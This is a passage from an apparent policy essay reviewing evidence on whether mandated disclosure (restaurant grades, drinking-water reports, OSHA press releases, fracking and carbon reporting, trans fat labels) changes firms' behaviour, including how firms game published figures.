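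Some of the problems with restaurant grades can be fixed. In *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021) worked on a system for Seattle and King County that ranks restaurants by their average critical violation points over up to four inspections. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusually strict or lenient inspector, and the rankings predict better than conventional grades. However, a restaurant's grade takes longer to reflect recent changes in its kitchen.

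### The re-examination of the Los Angeles result

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader came to question the Los Angeles result while planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and King County. They meant to use hospital admissions as a main outcome, but found that admissions for foodborne illness were so erratic that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. This made them wonder how Jin and Leslie had detected a fall in Los Angeles.

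Researchers later extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added records of the infections that doctors and laboratories must report. These showed that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before restaurant grading began. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Hospital admissions peaked in 1994 and then fell for years, probably in large part because egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, after the peak, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak had largely spared.

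Reported salmonella rates fell by 41% in 1998 in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, and by 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test by applying the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades. The apparent effect there was about as large as the one estimated for the real grades in Los Angeles.

The study had another problem besides the outbreak. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which clean kitchens shouldn't affect, as a second comparison. After grading began, admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8% or 9% in both places. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California therefore shows no effect from grading.

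But the original model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When the rest of Southern California is the comparison, this assumption blends the fall in foodborne illness and the rise in other digestive disorders into a single decline of about 5%. Compared with that decline, foodborne illness in Los Angeles seems to have dropped unusually fast and other digestive disorders to have risen unusually fast. These two gaps add up to an apparent effect of about a quarter, which comes entirely from the assumption.

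In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was statistically insignificant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, doubted that the grade cards' effect had spread from Los Angeles across Southern California. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. The cards also took months to go up, because Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, each due only one or two inspections a year. If the effect had spread from the cards, it should have appeared in Los Angeles first and elsewhere later. Instead, the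 apparent effect was the same size everywhere and began everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, which the egg outbreak explains much better.

Jin and Leslie's findings on scores and revenue stand so far, since Ho and colleagues neither re-examined them nor offered evidence against them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, also provides some evidence that diners pay attention to scores. It found that posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants, relative to the others.

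The finding that illness fell by 20% has not held up. Without it, we again have no good way to tell whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Grades may still prevent some illness. In an earlier abstract, Ho and colleagues say that sounder statistical designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects. In the terms of Fung and colleagues, the grades probably had effects, but nobody knows whether they were effective.

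### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, make the broadest case against disclosure rules. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such rules, covering everyone from pawnbrokers to dog breeders. They then surveyed research on whether disclosure rules improve people's decisions, and concluded that the rules chronically fail to do so. They criticize the standard form that a lawmaker makes one party give another, but they don't deny that information can help people.

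They think disclosure fails by its nature, because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers have to find a real problem, choose disclosure for good reasons and specify the right facts. Firms have to interpret the rule and assemble the data. Buyers then have to find the information, understand it, remember it and apply it to their own case, all while dealing with dozens of other forms. Craswell counts nine steps. If all nine were necessary and each had an 80% chance of success, disclosure would work about 13% of the time.

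Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that the costs of disclosure usually far exceed any benefits, and that it can displace better regulation because a legislature that has passed a disclosure rule can say it has dealt with the problem.

Craswell agrees with roughly 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but objects that they never say what would count as success. Most of the steps in disclosure can succeed partly. One study in their survey tested 200 patients on nutrition labels and found that only 22% could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of low-carb bread. Ben-Shahar and Schneider treat this as a failure. Craswell replies that the label may have informed 22% of people, and that somebody has to decide whether informing that many is worth the cost.

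Buyers may also need to understand less than such tests suggest. After nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994, high-fat salad dressings began losing market share much faster than before. A shopper can see that one bottle has less fat than another without knowing how many grams are healthy.

Craswell accepts that disclosures can do harm. In one experiment, Cornelia Pechmann showed people an advertisement that truthfully said UPS was cheaper than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. The advertisement led 37% of them to believe, wrongly, that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. Adding a line that limited the claim to morning delivery reduced this to 29%, but the share who correctly understood the morning price fell by more, from 47% to 33%.

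Whether a disclosure rule has failed also depends on what it is compared with. In the earlier example of ten buyers, a label that only 22% of them understood would leave the group about $18 worse off on average. That is better than doing nothing but worse than a ban, so a critic and a supporter of the label could both cite the figure.

Direct regulation can fail at many of the same steps. Suppose New York closed every restaurant that didn't earn an A. If inspectors were inconsistent or took bribes, the city would close some clean restaurants and leave some dirty ones open. Evidence that grades are unreliable is therefore a weak argument for replacing them with a rule that relies on the same inspections. Information overload, however, weakens disclosure more than it weakens a ban, because a ban doesn't depend on buyers reading anything.

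Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies best to long forms about complicated choices, and much less to a single figure that differs between brands.

### Telling people about their own use

Even a clear label can leave out facts a buyer needs about how they will use the product. Bar-Gill and Ferrari (2010), in *Informing Consumers About Themselves*, distinguish these from facts about the product itself. For example, the total a customer pays in credit card late fees depends on both the size of the fee and how often they pay late.

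Suppose one card has no annual fee and charges $35 for each late payment, while another costs $50 a year and has no late fee. A customer who understands both price lists and expects to pay late once a year will choose the first card. If they have misjudged their own habits and pay late four times, it costs them $140.

People are slow to correct this kind of mistake. Friends can warn each other about a faulty lawnmower, but one person's record of late payments is a poor guide to another's. Card companies have each customer's record and often know it better than the customer does. They have little reason to share it, because a customer who learns the true cost may use that knowledge to switch to a rival. Bar-Gill and Ferrari would therefore make card companies tell each customer how much that customer paid in late fees over the past year.

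This works only where a firm has a continuing relationship with its customers. A first-time buyer has no record with the firm, so the best substitute is a figure for the average customer, like the renewal figures in the payday experiment.

### Simple ratings and the people who pass them on

Loewenstein and colleagues think disclosure could work far better if regulators or intermediaries simplified and standardised it. The San Francisco researchers went beyond posting scores and tested a special alert on the Yelp pages of restaurants with the worst scores, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. The city had already published the underlying facts, and the gain came from showing them where people were choosing a restaurant.

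However, a simple rating does not reveal flaws in the grading system. A diner who sees an A in a window cannot tell that 99% of restaurants have one. Ho argues for publishing the detailed inspection records as well, so that intermediaries can check how well the grading works. Diners would never read those records, but researchers used such data to discover the problems in San Diego and New York. A prominent rating can also draw attention away from things it leaves out. Craswell gives the example of a car buyer who focuses on fuel economy and neglects crash safety.

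### A test for any product

These questions help to show whether buyers can protect themselves from a particular risk:

1. Does the person who buys the product suffer the harm?
2. Would two competent inspectors, working separately, reach about the same result?
3. Does the buyer see the result before committing to the purchase?
4. Can the buyer tell what it means for them, given how they will really use the product?
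5. Do the results differ enough between sellers to affect the choice?
6. Is there a safer option that the buyer can afford?

A "no" to any of these questions is a reason not to rely on buyers alone. If the answers are mostly "yes", the remaining task is to estimate what share of buyers they are true for, and whether that share is large enough for a label to work better than a ban.

Sunscreen does well on most of the questions. The buyer is the one who gets burned, laboratories can measure the protection, and shoppers can compare the numbers on different bottles. It does worse on the fourth, because the laboratory figure assumes a thicker layer than most people put on. A line on the bottle showing how much to apply might fix that, but a larger number wouldn't.

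## How firms respond when their practices are published

A disclosure rule can change how a firm behaves even if customers ignore the information. Diners barely reacted to calorie counts on menus, for example, but some restaurants changed what they offered. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study of archived fast-food menus from 2005 to 2011, when several American municipalities began requiring the counts. Chains with outlets in those places added healthier main dishes, compared with chains that had none there. The average calorie count of their main dishes did not fall relative to the other chains, presumably because their highest-calorie dishes gained calories.

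Similarly, the evidence that manufacturers respond to energy labels on appliances is much stronger than the evidence that shoppers do, which is fairly weak. In the European Union, so many appliances reached an A rating that regulators had to add A+ and A++.

Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floorboards. They suggest that managers either feel guilty about what they publish or, more likely, overestimate how many people are reading it. A manager who overestimates readership also overestimates *L*, the loss from publishing, so the effect might wear off once managers see that sales haven't changed.

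But some managers may be right to be nervous, because customers aren't the only people who read disclosures.

### Pressure from people who aren't customers

Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* describes three ways that publishing a polluter's figures could change its behaviour. Consumers, investors or employees who dislike pollution could take their money or labour elsewhere. Residents could lobby for stricter rules. Compiling the figures could also change decisions inside the organisation. Later studies add a fourth way, in which managers learn from their rivals' figures that their own plant does badly.

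A government choosing between laws would want to know why firms change their practices. If compiling the figures is what prompts the change, confidential reporting would be enough, and nobody outside the firm would have to understand the figures. If managers are reacting to a union, a newspaper or a rival, somebody outside the firm has to see the figures, though customers may not need to.

### Toxic chemicals

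The best-known case is the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' toxic emissions. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) traces it to the right-to-know movement and the chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed many nearby residents. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presented the programme as one of the country's most cost-effective ways to protect public health.

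Nobody had tracked toxic emissions before 1987, so there is no way to tell whether they were already falling. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for other causes of the decline at petroleum refineries. The refineries' toxic air emissions rose and fell closely with their emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulphur oxides, which the government regulates directly. Toxic emissions also fell when refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants. Much of the improvement therefore looks like a by-product of conventional regulation.

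Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxic releases. Bui thinks the inventory probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments the data they needed to write stricter rules. If so, disclosure led to more regulation in this case rather than replacing it.

Earlier studies had attributed the firms' response to investors, because the share prices of heavy polluters fell when the figures came out. These studies treated each company's share price as a separate test, but the EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many of the prices together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in petroleum companies' share prices. Bui and a co-author had also found no effect on house prices near polluting plants in Massachusetts.

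The emissions figures are open to doubt because factories estimate their own emissions, the early rules set no uniform method, and the EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants at a time. The large falls that factories reported have not always matched the readings from the EPA's air monitors. Some of the reporting may have improved since. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahren, Iverson and colleagues found that factories' lead figures became more accurate after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001. They used a statistical check called Benford's law, under which about 30% of the figures in many real sets of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Made-up figures often break this pattern.

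Errors can also make a place look worse than it is. A reporter for ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, looked for the companies behind an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the hot spot wasn't real.

Publishing accurate figures can still lead firms to reduce the wrong thing. The inventory counts pounds of chemicals, but a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that factories released fewer pounds in states that republished the data for their residents, but that republishing had little effect on health risks. In Fung and colleagues' terms, republishing had an effect but was not very effective.

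### Drinking water

Drinking water is a better test, because researchers have data from before the disclosure rule. Since 1998, American community water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers listing any violations of federal contaminant limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail the report to customers, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper.

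In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead compared large and small suppliers in Massachusetts before and after the change, using data on 517 water systems from 1990 to 2003. Large suppliers had been committing about one violation every two years. Having to mail the reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

Customers can't have done this by shopping around, because a water supplier is a local monopoly and people drink very little of the water they buy. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) estimate in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* that suppliers would lose only about 3% of household demand if every household switched to bottled water for drinking.

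Bennear and Olmstead first thought that suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that compiling the reports had taught managers anything, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Baker and colleagues later used national data from 1990 to 2001 and found that violations fell by about 33%, and that how suppliers disclosed mattered much less than whether they disclosed at all. The fall was no larger where customers were richer, and customers' politics made no difference. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that suppliers did learn from compiling the reports and improved their processes, which would also explain why the gains lasted at least four years.

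Neither account is fully convincing. A supplier might fear angry customers whatever their income or political party, and it is unclear what a manager could learn from violations already in the supplier's own records. Perhaps more senior people saw the violations because the supplier had to explain them to the public.

The national study also checked whether suppliers avoided an alarming violation by committing a less noticeable one. They could do this by adding disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no sign of this, but they couldn't rule out that suppliers took samples at convenient times or places, as Bennear and others had previously found some doing. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA, so the records are also incomplete.

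Exceeding the contaminant limits was illegal both before and after 1998. The change was that customers now heard about their supplier's violations. The study is good evidence for adding publicity to a performance standard, but it can't show what suppliers would do if disclosure were the only requirement.

### Workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines employers for breaking safety rules, but it inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. A local paper reported on one poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, the same day OSHA announced the plant's $73,275 penalty.

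*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used OSHA's penalty cut-off for issuing press releases as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first gets a press release. OSHA hadn't announced the cut-off publicly, so employers had no obvious way to stay below it. When a penalty was just high enough for a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73% fewer violations at later inspections than when it was just below the cut-off. Fewer of them had serious accidents too.

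Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the estimate depends a lot on the method, but on either figure a press release costs much less than the inspections needed to match it.

It is less obvious why the neighbours improved. Johnson found improvement only where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had one. This suggests that employers feared what their own workers would do with the news, such as quitting or demanding higher pay. News of a large fine might instead remind managers that inspectors exist, which would make the press release a cheap form of enforcement, but managers in places with weak unions could read about the same fines and did nothing. The two explanations overlap somewhat, since workers with a union behind them may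 also be more willing to call an inspector.

Unlike a disclosure rule, the press releases depended on a government agency to choose the worst offenders, write the story and send it to newspapers, and the agency could stop. Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that OSHA had issued none since January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration. By the summer of 2026, OSHA was again naming fined employers on its *News Releases* page.

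Mining provides a case closer to an ordinary disclosure rule. A 2010 law made American companies include their mines' accidents and safety citations in their annual reports. The safety regulator was already publishing the same facts for each mine. Mines still became safer after the change, according to research cited in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021). Since the facts had already been measured and published, the most likely cause is that more people saw them, or that executives knew more people would.

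### Fracking

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas by forcing water and chemicals into rock at high pressure. The waste water is very salty and can pollute rivers. Several US states responded by requiring drillers to disclose where they had fractured a well and which chemicals they had used.

Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon studied the results in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. They combined records of 154,324 wells with 325,351 measurements of surface water, so they didn't have to rely on drillers' own reports of pollution. After the rules took effect, concentrations of four salts associated with fracking fell by between 4.4% (strontium) and 17.8% (chloride). Their findings appear in Nanyang Technological University's *Can transparency and public pressure help mitigate environmental externalities and climate change?* (2025).

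Drillers also started about 5% fewer new wells, which accounts for roughly 14% of the improvement. Most of the rest seems to have come from cleaner drilling. Wells drilled after the rules took effect added less salt to the water than earlier ones, and drillers used fewer hazardous chemicals and had fewer spills and accidents.

Water pollution unrelated to fracking didn't show the same change, and neither did areas with conventional oil and gas wells, so a general clean-up of rivers is an unlikely explanation. Other rules aimed at fracking are harder to rule out. A state worried enough to require disclosure might also have tightened its wastewater rules at about the same time, which would affect the same salts in the same places.

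Water quality improved most in areas with more environmental groups and in counties with more local newspapers, which suggests that public pressure mattered. Few residents could interpret a list of drilling chemicals, but a local campaign group could find someone to do it. The harm fell on people who lived near the wells, most of whom had bought nothing from the driller, so this is one of the few cases in which disclosure reduced harm to third parties.

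### Carbon emissions

Carbon emissions are a harder test of public pressure, because the harm is spread over the whole world and neighbours have no special reason to complain. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program also helps separate the effects of publication from those of measurement, because large industrial sites had to start measuring their emissions in 2010 and report them to the EPA, which didn't publish any data until January 2012.

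*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American sites that reported their emissions to the EPA with similar sites in Canada, which had been publishing theirs since 2004. Emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9% after they were published. They hadn't fallen significantly while the sites were only measuring them and reporting them to the EPA.

This is the most direct evidence that confidential reporting wouldn't have been enough, but it has weaknesses. Nobody had measured emissions at most of these sites before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate them with a statistical model. Replacing a furnace also takes time, so a manager shocked by the first measurement in 2010 might not have finished until after 2012.

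Tomar attributes the cuts in emissions to managers studying one another's figures. Differences between sites in the same industry shrank by 20% to 31%. Sites that looked bad next to their rivals made larger cuts. Their standing in the data then public predicted the cuts, but newer figures that were not yet public did not. Firms that often looked up rivals' financial reports also cut more. The readers who mattered were specialists at competing firms, who can understand a boiler-by-boiler account of emissions far better than customers can.

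A firm that learns a rival does better still needs a reason to improve. Tomar found larger emissions cuts in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, and concluded that firms were worried about future laws. There was no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public.

In Britain, firms had even less new information to publish. From 2013, listed companies had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but verified emissions for each of many of their power stations and factories were already public through the European Union's carbon market. Downar and colleagues used these records to compare companies under the British rule with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in their gross margins. Companies with many sites across many countries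 and industries tended to cut less.

Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, found that British companies already publishing their emissions by choice cut them by 11.8% after reporting became mandatory, relative to foreign companies that also published voluntarily. Grewal thinks the rule mattered because it forced their rivals to publish. A company that had looked clean among the volunteers could turn out to be fairly dirty once everyone reported, and companies whose ranking worsened made larger cuts. So did companies in dirty industries, which stood to lose the most from a future carbon tax.

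The British results have several competing explanations. The same law introduced other environmental reporting duties, which Downar and colleagues acknowledge could have contributed. Several British carbon taxes and trading schemes were also in force, and Grewal left out companies that might have been responding to something else. Downar and colleagues couldn't see emissions outside Europe, where companies might have moved some of theirs.

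Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, reviewed the British studies and found convincing evidence that emissions fell, but not proof that the disclosure rule caused the fall. Nobody has established why companies acted. Witney also thinks the cuts were "low hanging fruit" that companies can't repeat every year. The studies cover only emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, not those from its suppliers or the use of its products, which make up the larger share for most companies.

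The American programme may end before anyone resolves this. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of it, and the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said it did nothing material for health or the environment, according to CBS News's *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program*. His claim is hard to reconcile with a cut of 7.9%. Some businesses asked the agency to keep at least part of the programme, partly because it helps them show foreign governments and customers that their products are low in carbon, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). By November 2026 the EPA still hadn't made a final decision. It had postponed the deadline for the 2025 figures to March 2027, and two environmental groups had sued over the delay, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand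 GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026).

### Improving the figure without reducing the harm

Firms that dislike a figure they have to publish can also change it without changing much else. The American carbon programme usually applies only to sites that emit more than 25,000 tons a year. Yang, Muller and Liang compared power plants above and below this threshold in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. Plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to plants that didn't.

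But some companies owned plants on both sides of the threshold. In a summary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the researchers say these companies' small plants became 25% to 60% dirtier per unit of electricity. The companies seem to have moved some emissions to plants where nobody would publish them.

The programme may still have reduced emissions overall. Suppose a company has one plant that emits a million tons and another that emits 15,000, and production stays the same at both. A 7% cut at the large plant saves 70,000 tons, while a 60% rise at the small one adds 9,000. In a company with many small plants, such increases would offset more of the saving. The shifting also makes the 7% figure less reliable, because the small plants that became dirtier appear to be in the comparison group. If so, part of the 7% reflects higher emissions at those plants rather than cuts at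 the large ones.

Yang, Muller and Liang attribute the cuts to shareholders, because plants owned by listed companies (10%) and by companies in the S&P 500 share index (14%) made larger cuts. Tomar found little sign of shareholder influence across industry as a whole. Power companies may be more exposed to investors, or large listed companies may have had cheaper ways to cut.

Surgeons can improve their published death rates by choosing lower-risk patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the adjustment leaves out. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite examined the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using the records of elderly patients in Medicare,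 the public insurance programme.

"Is More Information Better?" examined the effects of publishing surgeons' and hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. It followed heart attack patients as well as bypass patients, because a surgeon can turn away a risky patient but can't decide who has a heart attack. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier on average than before, relative to other states. Surgeons did more operations, with the additional ones going to healthier patients. Costs rose, and outcomes got worse for sicker patients. Somebody who looked only at the published death rates could have missed this. The study covers only the first few years and acknowledges that report cards might do better in the longer run.

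A simpler option is to publish a wrong figure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines nutrition labels because many people cite them as a model for AI. When the FDA tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that the labels on 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Shoppers can't sue under federal law, but competitors can. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice.

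The 1994 figure shows that being able to check a label in a laboratory is of limited use if no laboratory does it. Any number that firms calculate themselves has the same problem, including the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The 1994 figure doesn't show that half of all calorie counts are wrong, because it covers two vitamins and dates from the year the labels became compulsory.

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this in 2005 with experiments in which one person estimated the value of a jar of coins, with advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and in some of the experiments the estimator knew this. Loewenstein and colleagues report that advisers with this conflict of interest did better when it was disclosed, and the people they advised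 did worse.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the listener worse off for two reasons. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict feels freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, and people in a related survey said that exaggerating was less unethical after disclosure. Listeners also don't discount the advice enough. If the adviser adds an extra $4 and the listener takes off only $2, the listener ends up further from the truth. In later experiments by Sah and colleagues, people trusted advice less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like calling the adviser corrupt. In several of these experiments, they became more likely to comply.

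Most of this evidence comes from laboratory games, and it concerns disclosing a motive rather than a measured result. Publishing its violations doesn't make a water supplier freer to pollute. The experiments are more relevant to a firm that publishes a general warning about a practice and then feels that anyone who deals with the firm has accepted the risk.

### Conditions that go with improvement

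Four conditions recur in the cases where publication seems to have reduced harm, though none of the studies varied them one at a time.

Disclosure is more likely to change what firms do if it includes a number that people can compare between firms. The results of the carbon studies depend on such comparisons, because a manager can't learn from a page of prose that a plant is doing worse than its rivals. A number is also harder to rewrite than a text such as an AI developer's safety framework. But comparison gives firms a motive to game the number as well as to improve it, and this was part of the trouble with publishing surgeons' death rates. It helps if someone outside the firm takes the measurement, as in the fracking study, and if the number tracks the harm better than pounds of mixed chemicals do.

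Published figures also have to be linked to someone who can be blamed. OSHA's press releases named a workplace that people nearby would recognise, and the fracking rules identified individual wells. For carbon and mine safety in annual reports, the useful step was to add up the figures from each site and publish the total under the company's name. Neighbours and workers need to know about the site, while investors and rivals may need to know about the whole company. Publishing both site and company figures would make it harder to hide emissions at a small plant.

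The third condition is an organised audience. Unions, environmental groups and local newspapers all made a difference in the studies that looked for such an audience, and firms did not improve at all where unions were weak. Drinking water is a partial exception, since suppliers improved regardless of who their customers were. But the EPA and state regulators were watching those suppliers, and a firm with no such regulator probably needs somebody else to watch it.

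Finally, firms need a fairly cheap way to improve. Drillers could switch chemicals, and an employer can put up a guardrail. According to interviews that Witney cites, many British companies in energy-intensive industries cut emissions because they found ways to save money. In these cases, the profit from carrying on as before (*g*) was small or even negative, so a modest *L* was enough. One-time cuts of about 8% are roughly what one would expect if firms made the cheap changes and stopped when further ones became expensive.

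## Products for which both disclosure and restriction were tried

Governments have tried both disclosure and restriction on a few hazards, and these cases come closest to testing whether disclosure can replace restriction. The carbon studies suggest that firms required to disclose make only the cheap changes. If that is also true for these hazards, a later restriction should still reduce them substantially.

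The effects of disclosure and restriction are rarely easy to compare. Disclosure usually comes first, so the restriction is credited only with reducing the harm that remained after labeling, which is probably the hardest to reduce. The alarm that leads to a label can also make firms change their products before any law requires it.

### Trans fat on American labels

The FDA announced its trans fat labeling rule in 2003, and the rule took effect in January 2006. The agency estimated that the average American ate 4.6 grams of artificial trans fat a day in 2003 and about 1 gram in 2012, when there was still no national restriction.

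Blood samples also show a large fall in trans-fatty acids. *Plasma trans-fatty acid concentrations in fasting adults declined* (Vesper, Caudill and colleagues, 2017) found that levels in a representative sample of adults were 54% lower in 2009–10 than in 1999–2000. *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010* (Restrepo, 2020) found that levels fell by 62% among people aged 6 to 19.

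These surveys can't show how much of the fall the label caused. They cover only two points in time, the first about six years before the label took effect. Between those points, cities and states began restricting the oils in restaurants, and Restrepo cites an estimate that the share of Americans living under such a rule rose from 3% to 20% between 2007 and 2010. McDonald's, Burger King and other chains were also dropping the oils on their own.

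*Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell* (Restrepo 2017) reports that blood levels of a trans fat typical of dairy products fell by 51%, almost as much as the 59% fall in the type typical of partially hydrogenated oils. The drop in the dairy type is odd because food companies weren't taking trans fat out of milk. But that type also occurs in the oils, which may explain much of the drop.

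Otite, Jacobson and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods*, identified 360 supermarket products that had at least 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving in 2007, and followed the 270 that were still on sale in 2011. By then manufacturers had reduced the trans fat in 66% of them, and the average had fallen from 1.9 grams per serving to 0.9.

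The average cut in trans fat shrank from 30% in the first year to 12% over the next two and 3% in the last. The 124 products that still had at least 0.5 grams in 2011 averaged 1.9 grams, the same as the whole group in 2007. Popcorn averaged 3.8 grams per serving, nearly twice the World Health Organization's target for a whole day.

This probably understates the label's effect, since companies had known about it since 2003 and the sample excluded any products they had already reformulated by 2007. Technical necessity is unlikely to explain why some products still contained the oils. In *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014) found comparable products without them in every type of food they checked. The remaining firms seem to have judged that *L*, their loss from disclosure, was smaller than *g*, their profit from continuing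 to use the oils.

Some firms also reformulated to suit the label. American rules let a company print "0 g" of trans fat for anything under 0.5 grams per serving. In the supermarket study, half of the 146 products that got below that threshold still contained partially hydrogenated oil. Clapp and colleagues found the oils in 9% of 4,340 top-selling packaged foods, and 84% of those were labelled as having 0 grams of trans fat. Otite and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 grams per serving in three such products. At that rate, seven servings a day would contain about 2 grams, the WHO's daily limit.

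### New York's restaurants

The federal trans fat label didn't apply to restaurants. In 2005, New York City's health department asked restaurants to voluntarily stop using oils containing artificial trans fat. About half used them before the campaign, and about half still did a year later. The city passed a restriction in December 2006 and phased it in from July 2007. By November 2008, fewer than 2% of restaurants were still using the oils, according to *Cholesterol Control Beyond the Clinic* (2009), by Sonia Angell and colleagues.

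Angell and colleagues (2012), in *Change in trans fatty acid content of fast-food purchases*, collected thousands of lunchtime receipts from 11 fast-food chains before and after the restriction. The average purchase contained 2.4 grams less trans fat in 2009 than in 2007, and only about half a gram more saturated fat, so restaurants hadn't simply swapped one harmful fat for another. Customers in poor neighbourhoods benefited as much as those in rich ones. The study had no comparison city, and some chains might have cut trans fat anyway.

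Blood tests from 2004 and 2013–14 help to separate the effect of the restriction from that of the label. Science News reported in *A ban on artificial trans fats in NYC restaurants* that trans fat levels fell by about 51% in New Yorkers who rarely ate out and by about 62% in those who ate at least four restaurant meals a week. The researchers thought the federal label had probably contributed to the decline among those who rarely ate out. The frequent diners started with about a fifth more trans fat in their blood than the others and ended with about the same amount. Both samples were small, at just over 200 people each.

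Eleven counties in New York State restricted trans fat in restaurants between 2007 and 2011, while others didn't. Packaged food carried the same federal trans fat label in every county. Three or more years after the restrictions took effect, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen by 6.2% more in the counties with restrictions than in similar urban counties without them. The restrictions therefore seem to have had some benefit beyond any from the label, but mostly through restaurant food, which the label had never covered. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether a ban on trans fat in packaged food would have worked better than the label.

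### Denmark's limit and the American ban

Denmark went straight to a performance standard. Resolve to Save Lives' *Trans Fat Elimination Policy in Denmark* (2023) explains that artificial trans fat could make up at most 5% of an oil or fat for the rest of 2003, and at most 2% from January 2004. The limit also applied to imports and restaurant meals.

Most of the fall in Danish trans fat consumption came before the legal limit. According to *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* (Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues, 2017), Danes ate 4.5 grams a day in 1976 and 1.5 grams in 1995, after several other measures. The limit then virtually eliminated artificial trans fat.

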